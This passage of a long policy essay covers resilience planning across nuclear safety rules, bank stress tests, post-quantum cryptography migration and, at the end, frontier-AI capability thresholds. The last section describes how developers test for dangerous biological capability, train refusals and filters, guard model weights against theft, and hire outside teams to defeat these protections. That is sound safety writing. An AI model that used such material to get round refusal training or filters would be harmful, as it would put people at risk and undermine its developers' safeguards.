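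The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade body, has put the cost of the industry's safety work after Fukushima, including FLEX, at about $4 billion. That is roughly $40 million for each of the hundred or so reactors then operating, near the bottom of the European Commission's estimate of €30 million to €200 million per reactor. Portable equipment is cheap because it does not need its own bunker at every reactor and the same pump can replace several systems. However, exhausted staff may have to move it through debris in the dark, and at a reactor with a coping time of 40 minutes, they might not connect it in time.

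FLEX assumes that the power has failed for any reason, but the equipment still has to survive whatever caused the failure. A pump is useless if the flood that disabled the main generators also floods the building where the pump is stored. Someone therefore has to decide how high a flood the building must withstand, which requires judging how likely floods of different heights are.

The NRC's five commissioners disagreed on this question. After Fukushima, plants recalculated their flood and earthquake hazards with newer data, and some hazards exceeded what the plants were originally designed to withstand. In 2016 the NRC's staff proposed a permanent rule requiring owners to protect their plants against the updated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to make the FLEX equipment and procedures compulsory but to drop that requirement (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NRC Guts a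 Critical Safety Regulation*, 2019). Stephen Burns and Jeff Baran dissented (Morgan Lewis, *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident*, 2019).

The majority preferred to handle the new hazard data plant by plant. The NRC said it would continue to consider whether individual plants needed further improvements, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons*. This approach could provide the same protection without making a plant on high ground pay for flood defences it does not need. But it leaves owners with no general duty to protect the equipment from the worst flood they themselves now consider possible. The dissenters had the better argument, since the industry had already spent most of the money and the remaining question was whether the equipment would work when needed.

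The NRC may soon give likelihood a larger role. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides, describes its July 2026 proposal to sort accidents into classes by how often the triggering event is likely to happen. Plants could analyse rarer events with less conservative methods, and events below a further cut-off would need no regulatory treatment unless another rule required it. The NRC planned to publish the final rule in December 2026. Such cut-offs save work on remote dangers, but they depend on the kind of frequency estimates that Fukushima discredited.

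### Nineteen American banks in 2009

A nuclear operator can publish a weakness and take several years to repair it, but a bank that discloses one may lose its depositors and lenders within days. In early 2009 investors did not know how much American banks would lose on mortgages and other loans, and many assumed the worst about all of them. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve decided to examine the 19 largest banks, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

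Supervisors gave each bank a baseline forecast and one adverse scenario. In the second, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by 22% that year and another 7% the next, and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. The banks estimated their losses and income for two years, and supervisors checked and often changed the figures. Supervisors then compared each bank's remaining capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, with a minimum standard. One part of the standard required common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, to equal at least 4% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

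In a simplified example, a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $10 billion of common equity. In the scenario, it earns $6 billion before losses and loses $13 billion on loans, which leaves $3 billion of common equity. It needs $4 billion, so it is $1 billion short.

Supervisors published each bank's results on 7 May 2009. They estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in the adverse scenario, and that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America. The ten banks had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any that could not.

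That promise made the results easier to believe. A supervisor with no money to offer has a strong reason to understate a bank's losses, because announcing a large shortfall could start a run that destroys the bank. Investors know this, so they distrust good results. With the Treasury's money available, supervisors could publish bad news with less risk of a run, and lenders knew that a bank with a shortfall would still reach the required standard. Nine of the ten banks met their targets without new public money, and only GMAC, a car-finance company, needed the Treasury's help.

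Investors also learned from the figures themselves. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2010 that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Share prices fell at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. Even so, the test probably gets too much credit for ending the panic. Bank shares had been recovering since March, and the Federal Reserve was supporting credit markets in many other ways.

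The adverse scenario was also fairly mild. It assumed unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, but the actual figure was 9.3%. The banks were lucky that unemployment in 2010, at 9.6%, was lower than in the scenario.

### Europe's weaker version

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010, and only seven failed. Their scenario assumed losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, including 23.1% on five-year Greek bonds, but none on bonds they planned to keep. As ForexLive pointed out at the time, this excluded the possibility that a government would default, although many observers thought the risk was real. In 2012, private investors gave up more than half the face value of their Greek bonds.

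Passing a stress test gave false confidence in some European banks. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July 2010, but that November the cost of rescuing its banks forced the country to ask for an international bailout. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the following year's test comfortably, then needed a government rescue within three months.

The American and European results probably differed for reasons beyond the scenarios. Europe had no common fund ready to recapitalise banks, and some governments could barely afford to rescue their own. A scenario with a government default would have exposed losses that nobody had agreed to cover.

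### Do banks learn to fit the test?

The Federal Reserve has tested large banks every year since 2011, and since 2020 the results have helped set how much capital each must hold. This gives banks a strong incentive to do well in the test, but doing well may not make them safer.

Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala of Columbia University found in 2015 that stress test results had become predictable. The losses projected in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated across the banks that took both tests. A bank that can predict its results can move towards assets that the test treats leniently. In 2020 Marcia Millon Cornett and colleagues found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks in the quarter when a test began, and reversed the improvement afterwards. Some effects are real, though. Large American banks hold more than twice as much high-quality capital,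 relative to their risk-weighted assets, as they did at the start of 2009.

The most serious case involved a different regulator, the government agency that tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists in the Federal Reserve system, studied this test. The agency had published the whole model and did not update the key estimates as the mortgage market changed. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. Publishing the model was one fault. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices, and the rules made the model slow to correct.

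The Federal Reserve is now making its stress tests more open. Banks had long complained that secret models produced large, unexplained changes in their capital requirements, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October it published details of its models and proposed inviting public comment on each year's scenarios and on major model changes before using them. Michael Barr, one of its governors, voted against the October proposals and warned that they would weaken the tests. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve finalized that year's scenario, in which unemployment reaches 10%, and froze banks' existing stress-test requirements until 2027 while it worked on the models.

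Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes and helps banks plan. The experience of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that the slow procedure for changing a published model may be more dangerous than publishing it. One protection is to use more scenarios, as Glasserman and Tangirala recommend. The Federal Reserve has also run exploratory scenarios that do not affect capital requirements, so banks gain little by preparing specially for them.

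### AI in finance

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused British financial regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, to run AI-specific stress tests. The tests would prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). At the time, neither regulator ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

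The Bank rejected the accusation. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), agreed that stress tests are valuable for AI because the technology's future is so uncertain, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank is instead analysing a range of AI scenarios and plans to include them in its wider stress testing. It is also working to add AI scenarios to tests of how the financial system copes with cyberattacks and breakdowns. An industry group that the Bank helps to lead has published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools.

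The FCA was more doubtful about new measures. It said that rigid AI-specific rules might not keep pace with the technology, according to The Paypers' *FCA and Bank of England urged to adopt AI stress tests*, and it has argued that its existing rules are flexible enough. That is a reasonable objection to detailed rules, but a stress test does not need them, because a supervisor can assume that a system fails without deciding how firms should build it. In January 2026 the FCA started a review, led by its former executive Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has also asked both regulators for more work on AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) in payments and financial markets.

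The method used for nuclear plants would also suit some AI failures. Supervisors could assume that a major AI provider stops working for three days and ask each bank how long it could keep screening payments for fraud. The test would be the same whether the cause was a cyberattack, a faulty update or a legal dispute. If a bank's staff could check payments by hand for six hours before the backlog became unmanageable, its coping time would be six hours.

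Market shocks are harder to test for, because the danger may come from how firms behave together. If many trading agents respond to falling prices in the same way, each firm could pass its own test while their combined sales cause a crash. Breeden says the Bank is working with other countries on simulations to learn when AI agents might "herd" like this, and how their designers could prevent it. The results will depend on which agents the researchers simulate. Firms may replace those agents within months, so a reassuring result from last year's models could give the same false confidence as Dexia's pass.

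The regulators also have no equivalent of the Treasury's 2009 promise. A central bank can lend money to a bank that runs short, but it cannot replace a failed AI provider. Firms would need a second provider or trained staff, and would need to practise switching to them. The Treasury can designate important technology companies as critical third parties, which lets financial regulators oversee the services they sell to banks. The committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied in April, more than a year after the scheme began, the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had designated none.

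## Encryption and quantum computers: inventories, replaceable parts and dated deadlines

Nearly all secure internet traffic depends on a few mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, and a bank may never learn that an outsider can read its encrypted messages. Nobody has built a quantum computer that large. Estimates of when someone will do so range from about five to forty years from now, and a few specialists think it will never happen. Governments have set deadlines for replacing the vulnerable methods anyway. In December 2026, officials and two AI companies revealed that AI models had found weaknesses in encryption already in use, a danger those deadlines were not designed for.

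### What a quantum computer would break

Two computers that have never been in contact need a shared secret key before they can encrypt anything. They agree on one using public-key cryptography, in which each side publishes one number and keeps a related number private. An eavesdropper would have to factor a huge number (in the RSA system) or solve a similar problem called the discrete logarithm (in elliptic-curve systems) to work out the private number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do both quickly. Quantum computers have a much smaller advantage against the ciphers that encrypt the data, and longer keys can offset it.

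Public-key methods are mainly used for key establishment, the exchange that produces the shared secret, and for digital signatures, which show that a message or software update really comes from its supposed sender. Forging a signature requires a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery, but an eavesdropper can record an encrypted conversation today, including the exchange that set up its key, and use a quantum computer to work out the key years later. American officials say adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Data that must stay secret for a long time therefore needs new encryption well before such a computer exists.

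### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put this into a simple formula in 2015. There is already a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and *z* is the number of years until the machine exists. The last message encrypted the old way goes out in year *y* and has to stay secret until year *x* + *y*.

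Suppose an organisation starts migrating in 2026, needs seven years to finish, and holds data that must stay secret for ten years. It sends its last vulnerable message in 2033, and that message must stay secret until 2043.

| Machine arrives | Years left (*z*) | Traffic that becomes readable too early | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 13 years' worth, from 2020 to 2033 | 2013 |
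| 2035 | 9 | 8 years' worth, from 2025 to 2033 | 2018 |
| 2040 | 14 | 3 years' worth, from 2030 to 2033 | 2023 |
| 2045 | 19 | None | 2028 |

Exposed traffic equals *x* + *y* − *z*. If the quantum computer arrives in 2030, nearly half of the exposed messages were sent before 2026. Migration cannot protect copies of those messages that others already hold.

The organisation can reduce its losses by moving its most sensitive systems first. If moving them takes two years instead of seven and the quantum computer arrives in 2035, three years of their traffic is exposed instead of eight.

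For most signatures, *x* is zero, because they are at risk only once someone can forge them. Long-lived equipment is an exception. For example, if a satellite checks its software updates against a key fixed in its hardware, the signature method used with that key must stay secure for as long as the satellite flies.

NIST, the US agency that sets civilian encryption standards, estimates that adopting quantum-resistant encryption across existing technology could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that some experts expect a quantum computer capable of breaking current encryption in 10 to 20 years. Planners can see the risk without settling on a date for that computer, because even if migration takes only ten years and the computer takes twenty, information that must stay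 secret for more than ten years is at risk.

### How far away is the machine?

According to a US government audit, most experts expect a quantum computer that can break current encryption eventually, possibly as soon as the 2030s. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that Microsoft and other companies have warned it could come within five years. Adam Back, a cryptographer, thinks quantum computers will take 20 to 40 years to pose a threat. At the end of 2024, Mosca and a colleague published a survey of 32 specialists, who gave an average chance of between 19% and 34% that a code-breaking machine would exist within ten years, depending on how one reads the ranges they chose. Several of these people have money at stake. Mosca co-founded a company that sells protection against quantum attacks, and Back runs a bitcoin company, whose currency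 depends on elliptic-curve signatures that such a machine could break.

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break common encryption have dropped quickly. Size is usually measured in qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Qubits are prone to errors, so a useful machine needs many of them for error correction. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. He assumed hardware of the same quality, so the reduction came from better algorithms and error correction. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a common elliptic-curve system in minutes.

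This makes the number of qubits hard to use as a warning sign. Unlike the height of the Thames Barrier's gates, the threshold here can change, and it fell by a factor of twenty in six years. A government that decided in 2019 to act once somebody built a machine with five million qubits would have looked cautious, because that was a quarter of the estimated requirement. By 2025 the estimate had fallen to about one million, so the government would have been planning to act after the danger had arrived. A foreign intelligence agency might also build the machine secretly.

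The Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise will prevent quantum computers from ever working at a useful scale. Google weakened his case in December 2024 by showing that using more qubits for error correction lowered a chip's error rate. But the chip stored only one corrected qubit, and a code-breaking machine would need more than a thousand. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist in New Zealand, objects instead that researchers set the published records for quantum factoring with numbers chosen to be easy. In 2025 he and Stephan Neuhaus used a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog trained to bark three times to match those records.

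They are right about the records, but small factoring results may be a poor guide to future progress. Factoring a small number reliably takes most of the error correction needed to factor a large one, so progress could look negligible for years and then come very fast. Gutmann's point about priorities is stronger. Human error causes most data breaches, according to IBM figures cited in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), and a security team that spends its year replacing algorithms has less time to fix the ordinary faults that criminals exploit now.

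### Finding the old encryption and replacing it

An organisation first needs an inventory of its cryptography, because public-key cryptography is built into web servers, door passes, payment terminals, software updates and equipment that other companies supply. NIST's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes tools that find where and how an organisation uses cryptography. Some scan network traffic, while others search program code or collect the certificates that identify servers. A useful inventory entry records the algorithm, the key length, who owns the system, how long its data must stay secret, and whether it can be updated remotely.

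Next, the organisation ranks its systems. Coker reports that NIST wants agencies to start with key establishment for data that is especially sensitive or must stay secret for a long time. An agency would therefore protect diplomatic cables before routine catering orders, even if both travel over the same kind of connection.

The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that, as far as anyone knows, quantum computers cannot solve quickly either. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM handles key establishment and ML-DSA handles signatures. Both depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to find a particular grid point given only its approximate location. The third standard, SLH-DSA, makes signatures from hash functions, an older tool for producing short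 fingerprints of data.

Any of these could also fail, so planners want cryptographic agility, which NIST defines as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. Web browsers already have some agility. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the methods it supports and the server picks one, so a company can introduce a new method with a software update and retire the old one later. A cheap sensor with its algorithm fixed in a chip has no agility. If that algorithm fails, the owner can only replace the sensor or disconnect it.

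Agility creates risks if organisations add new encryption methods without removing old ones. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many web servers and browsers into using deliberately weak encryption from the 1990s, when American law restricted exports of strong encryption. The servers still supported the weak encryption although almost nobody needed it.

A hybrid scheme protects against a bad choice of algorithm. Two computers run an old key exchange and a new one, then mix both results into a single key. An eavesdropper has to break both exchanges to recover it. Hybrids need more computing and make systems more complicated, and EconoTimes reports that NIST has warned this complexity can introduce security risks.

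Purchasing rules prevent the problem from growing. Otto (2026) explains in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. In an invented example, an agency has 12,000 devices that nobody can update. Each costs $2,000 to replace, and the agency replaces 1,000 a year as they wear out. If it buys only quantum-resistant models from the start of 2027, routine purchases will replace 4,000 devices by the end of 2030, and replacing the other 8,000 early will cost $16 million. If the rule had started four years sooner, early replacement would have cost $8 million. Unlike the vaccine contracts with break clauses, these purchases cost little extra even if the danger never comes.

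### The deadlines

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). It requires the civilian federal systems whose failure would do the most damage, designated "high value assets" and "high impact systems", to use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The later deadline for signatures makes sense because attackers can't forge them with a quantum computer until a capable one exists.

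The order gave each agency 30 days to name an official to lead the work. It also gave the council that writes federal purchasing rules until 19 December 2026 to propose that contractors meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The requirement for contractors could matter more than the deadlines for agencies, because most federal software comes from companies that sell the same products to everyone else. By March 2027 the cybersecurity agency CISA must publish the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the algorithms in a product.

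The order provides no money, though, and makes everything in it subject to available funds. According to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026), it also required agencies to draw up their migration plans by the end of October, about five months before suppliers will know what a standard list of algorithms should contain.

The older target for everything else is 2035. *The Complete US Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Regulatory Framework in 2026* (2026) describes five phases of civilian work running to that year, while the defence department has set deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for all its systems.

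In late October, NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) explained how the agency would phase out the vulnerable methods. NIST would "deprecate" them after 2030, meaning that organisations could continue to use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the 2030 date applies to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, so organisations can't avoid it by using longer keys. The five years between the two dates allow for old equipment and less important systems.

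Other governments chose similar dates. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told large organisations to find their vulnerable systems by 2028, move the most important ones by 2031 and finish by 2035. Australia wants its government to stop using the vulnerable methods by the end of 2030, and the European Union has the same target for high-risk systems. In January 2026 a G7 group of financial authorities called for banks and other financial firms to coordinate their migration and move critical systems between 2030 and 2032. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, aim to finish in 2029.

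These dates are useful for administration even without a good forecast. A supplier will not redesign a product for a customer who might want it someday, and a finance ministry seldom funds work without a deadline. Governments that agree on roughly the same years also give suppliers a large market at once. The dates become a problem when officials treat them as estimates of when the danger begins.

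### Twenty-four agencies without a full inventory

American agencies were instructed in 2022 to prepare. Between February 2024 and September 2025, GAO, the congressional audit office, examined whether 24 of them kept an annual inventory of vulnerable cryptography, had estimated the cost of replacing it, and had tested the new algorithms. None had fully done all three, and FedScoop reports that only one had fully done any of them.

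Most of the inventories missed some of the agency's high-impact systems or high-value assets. Some left out the operating system or listed only some of the vulnerable algorithms. The 2030 deadline applies to high-impact systems and high-value assets, so an agency could meet it for everything on its list and still leave important data exposed.

GAO found several causes. Agencies lacked procedures for maintaining an inventory, tools to automate the search, a process for identifying the money they needed, plans to guide testing, and staff who understood cryptography. One department told the auditors that its unclassified systems supported more than four million devices. That is too many to inspect by hand, and their contents change whenever a supplier issues an update. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the policy, answered that it had always meant the inventories to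 become more detailed each year.

That defence is partly fair, because a rough list of the most sensitive systems is more useful than a perfect list that arrives in 2032. But three years after the first instruction, many agencies didn't have even a rough list. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, and twelve of the agencies agreed. The audit ended nine months before the executive order, so some agencies may have improved since. GAO finished a confidential version in September 2025 and spent most of the next year clearing a public version for release.

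### Reasons not to rush

In July 2024 the White House estimated that migrating civilian agencies to quantum-resistant cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, and warned that the figure was very uncertain. Much of the cost comes from replacing hardware that can't be updated. The new digital signatures are also larger. A signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a common RSA signature, according to Regenscheid (2026), a NIST specialist. Web pages can handle the larger signatures, but Regenscheid expects significant difficulty for satellite navigation signals and cars that exchange safety messages.

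Haste can also cause failures directly. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, warns that a rushed migration costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems down during the work. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he says he fears a repeat of the Year 2000 repairs without the years of planning and testing that those repairs had.

The new algorithms might also turn out to be weaker than the old ones. In 2022 researchers broke two candidates in NIST's competition that had been studied for years. Rainbow, a signature scheme based on a 2005 design, had reached the final round. In February Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM in Zurich, showed that a secret key for its smallest version could be recovered in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a key-establishment scheme based on a 2011 proposal, was one of four candidates that NIST had kept for a further round. That summer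 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, using a 1997 theorem that specialists had overlooked.

A government that had adopted SIKE early, without combining it with another method, would have replaced encryption that only a quantum computer not yet built could break with encryption that a cheap computer could break in an hour. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve exchange. After SIKE was broken, anyone who had recorded those connections would still have had to break the elliptic-curve exchange to read them.

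The argument against haste is therefore stronger for some systems than for others. Adding a hybrid key exchange to a web server is cheap and easy to undo, and it protects data that eavesdroppers are copying now, so there is little reason to delay. Changing the signature method fixed in a satellite or a car is expensive and nearly permanent, so an error would last for decades. For such equipment, the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends hash-based signatures, which are bulky and awkward to manage but rely on much older and better-understood mathematics.

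### Anthropic's lattice results

On 16 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave several cryptographers results about lattices that one of its unreleased models had found. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and the cryptographers' panel released CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The most important result is a new quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Designers give these lattices a repeating pattern to make keys smaller and calculations faster, and the attack exploits that pattern.

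The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time. As a simplified example, suppose the size of a problem is *n*. If the best attack takes 2ⁿ steps, increasing *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. If the attack takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, the same increase multiplies the work by only about 130,000. Defenders would then gain much less security by increasing *n*.

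The new attack is far too slow to be practical at the sizes in use. The panel estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards, and older attacks that need far less work are already impractical. The standards also increase security by adding blocks of a fixed size rather than using larger blocks, and the number of operations the attack needs rises steeply with the number of blocks. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

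CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but cannot say whether this will ever threaten the standards. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the standards over the long run. Some other results were reassuring. Anthropic's model found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers, or unstructured lattices with quantum computers. It also strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices.

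The panel advised organisations to continue migrating, because breaking today's RSA or elliptic curves would take far smaller quantum resources than the new attack. It also recommended the highest security level that each application can support, hybrids built on different mathematics, and systems that let their owners replace algorithms quickly. It asked NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. If the standards for key establishment and general signatures share one mathematical idea, a single discovery could damage both. The same reasoning led Operation Warp Speed to fund three types of vaccine.

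### The discoveries nobody has published

Two days later ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three main American federal offices for cybersecurity, disclosed in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration, and eight large technology companies supported the call.

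Many people assumed that the warning concerned the lattice papers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had reported them privately to the government. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

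CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government will name the affected methods or explain how serious the weaknesses are. They also have not disclosed whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Outsiders have tried to work this out from NSA's guidance. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred that an ordinary computer might be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority rather than an emergency. The guesses could be wrong, and Matishak and Martin point out that NSA's guidance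 does not describe any of the listed methods as broken.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move faster, "with both urgency and care". It also wanted to reassess how long the older methods would remain adequate, and Soghoian reports that it promised a faster timetable for withdrawing them. NIST had published the previous timetable five weeks earlier.

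### The same list for every attack

NSA's advice on 2 December was mostly familiar to operators of government networks. The agency asked them to list their public-key algorithms, identify equipment that nobody can update, and move web services to a current protocol with approved settings. Where an upgrade was not yet possible, it suggested larger versions of the old methods, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key, as a stopgap. Operators with a good inventory could start changing settings the same day, but others first had to find out which algorithms and equipment they had.

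None of this work depends on which attack comes first. A record that a payment system uses a certain elliptic curve is equally useful whether the threat is a quantum computer, an unexpected theorem or a programming error. If somebody improves Anthropic's lattice attack, the inventory will show where ML-KEM is running. By contrast, a plan that works backwards from a quantum computer in 2035 gives the operator no reason to do anything different in December 2026. In Mosca's formula, *z* has to be the time until any workable attack exists, and for some methods nobody outside a few laboratories and agencies can now say whether that time is long or short.

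This table compares kinds of key exchange across attacks in the same way. It shows whether an eavesdropper could read recorded traffic protected by each one.

| What happens | Elliptic curve only | Lattice only | Hybrid of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large quantum computer arrives | Readable | Secret | Secret |
| An ordinary computer can break elliptic curves | Readable | Secret | Secret |
| An ordinary computer can break the lattice standard | Secret | Readable | Secret |
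| Both methods fail | Readable | Readable | Readable |

The hybrid is at least as good as either method alone in every row, so it is close to a no-regret measure, though it adds computing and complexity. The last row, where both methods fail, may be more likely than it used to be, because AI models found weaknesses in some current methods and a new line of attack on structured lattices within months of each other. If both fail, the remaining defence is agility, which protects only future messages.

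The quantum deadlines helped here. NIST started its search for new standards in 2016 because of quantum computers, so tested replacements were available when AI models found flaws in the old methods. This was partly luck, because the replacements would not have helped if the flaw had been in lattices. In that case, an organisation that had moved everything to a fixed lattice system to meet its deadline would have been worse off than one that had not started.

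Migration time is also less fixed than the formula suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migrations to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. They control most of their own software and employ specialists. A department with four million devices cannot move that fast, although it can give its most sensitive connections hybrid protection first.

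Officials have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but operators who do not know which method is weak cannot tell which inventory entries are most urgent. CIRG had asked AI companies to share what they tried and which systems resisted attack. Soghoian cites a 6 December Reuters report that NSA had instead shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed security clearances and a first look at findings for any work that continues. Until officials name the affected methods, operators can rank their systems by how long the data must stay secret and how easily they can change the encryption.

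## Frontier AI: capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers often learn what a new AI model can do only after they have trained it. A general model that can find flaws in encryption may also be able to write attack software or answer questions about pathogens. Companies and governments therefore have to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and what its developer should do if a model has one of them.

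The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments commissioned the report after a summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed. AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their risks takes much longer to collect. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a shorter timescale, and it is harder because the developers hold most of the evidence and keep much of it secret.

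Researchers at Google DeepMind warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. They still reject waiting for proof where the harm would be severe, and propose acting early on some risks while deferring others. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also matches the response to the type of harm. It calls for quick containment of harms that are frequent and spread fast, steady monitoring of those that build up slowly, and capability thresholds set in advance for those that are widespread and hard to reverse.

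### A biological threshold, step by step

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such thresholds in 2023, explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model has a specified dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. People can support this promise whether they expect the danger next year or never. Those who expect it never to arrive should expect the promise to cost little more than the tests. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, later joined the company.

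Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer first describes the capability precisely. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field. The model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person more than about a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

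The developer then has to test whether the model has this capability. In the ideal experiment, one group would try to make the weapon with the model's help and another would try without it, but nobody can do this safely. Researchers could instead give both groups laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless organism. They could also let novices consult a human expert by text message, see where the advice helps most, and turn those exchanges into questions for the model. The cheapest test is a set of written questions about biology, and most developers relied on such tests when Karnofsky wrote.

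Answering the written questions is much easier than making a weapon, so a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores worse than people without AI is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert, but one that scores well might still be little help to someone whose cell culture keeps dying. The developer therefore uses the questions to rule the capability out. When scores are too high for that, the developer either runs a more realistic trial or applies the safeguards.

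The developer has to stop users from getting the dangerous advice, for example by training the model to refuse and filtering its answers. It also has to stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with a copy can remove the refusal training. An outside team then tries to defeat these protections. If the developer can't make them strong enough, it should not release the model or even store it. The developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, although it can loosen a filter that proves too strict.

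### How much margin?

Tests miss things, and safeguards take time to build, so Karnofsky recommends a buffer. The developer acts when a model seems close to the threshold instead of waiting until it has clearly crossed it. The size of the buffer depends on the speed of progress. If a measure of the capability doubles every *d* months and the safeguard takes *L* months to build, the alarm has to sound when the measure reaches this share of the dangerous level:

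share = 2^(−*L*/*d*)

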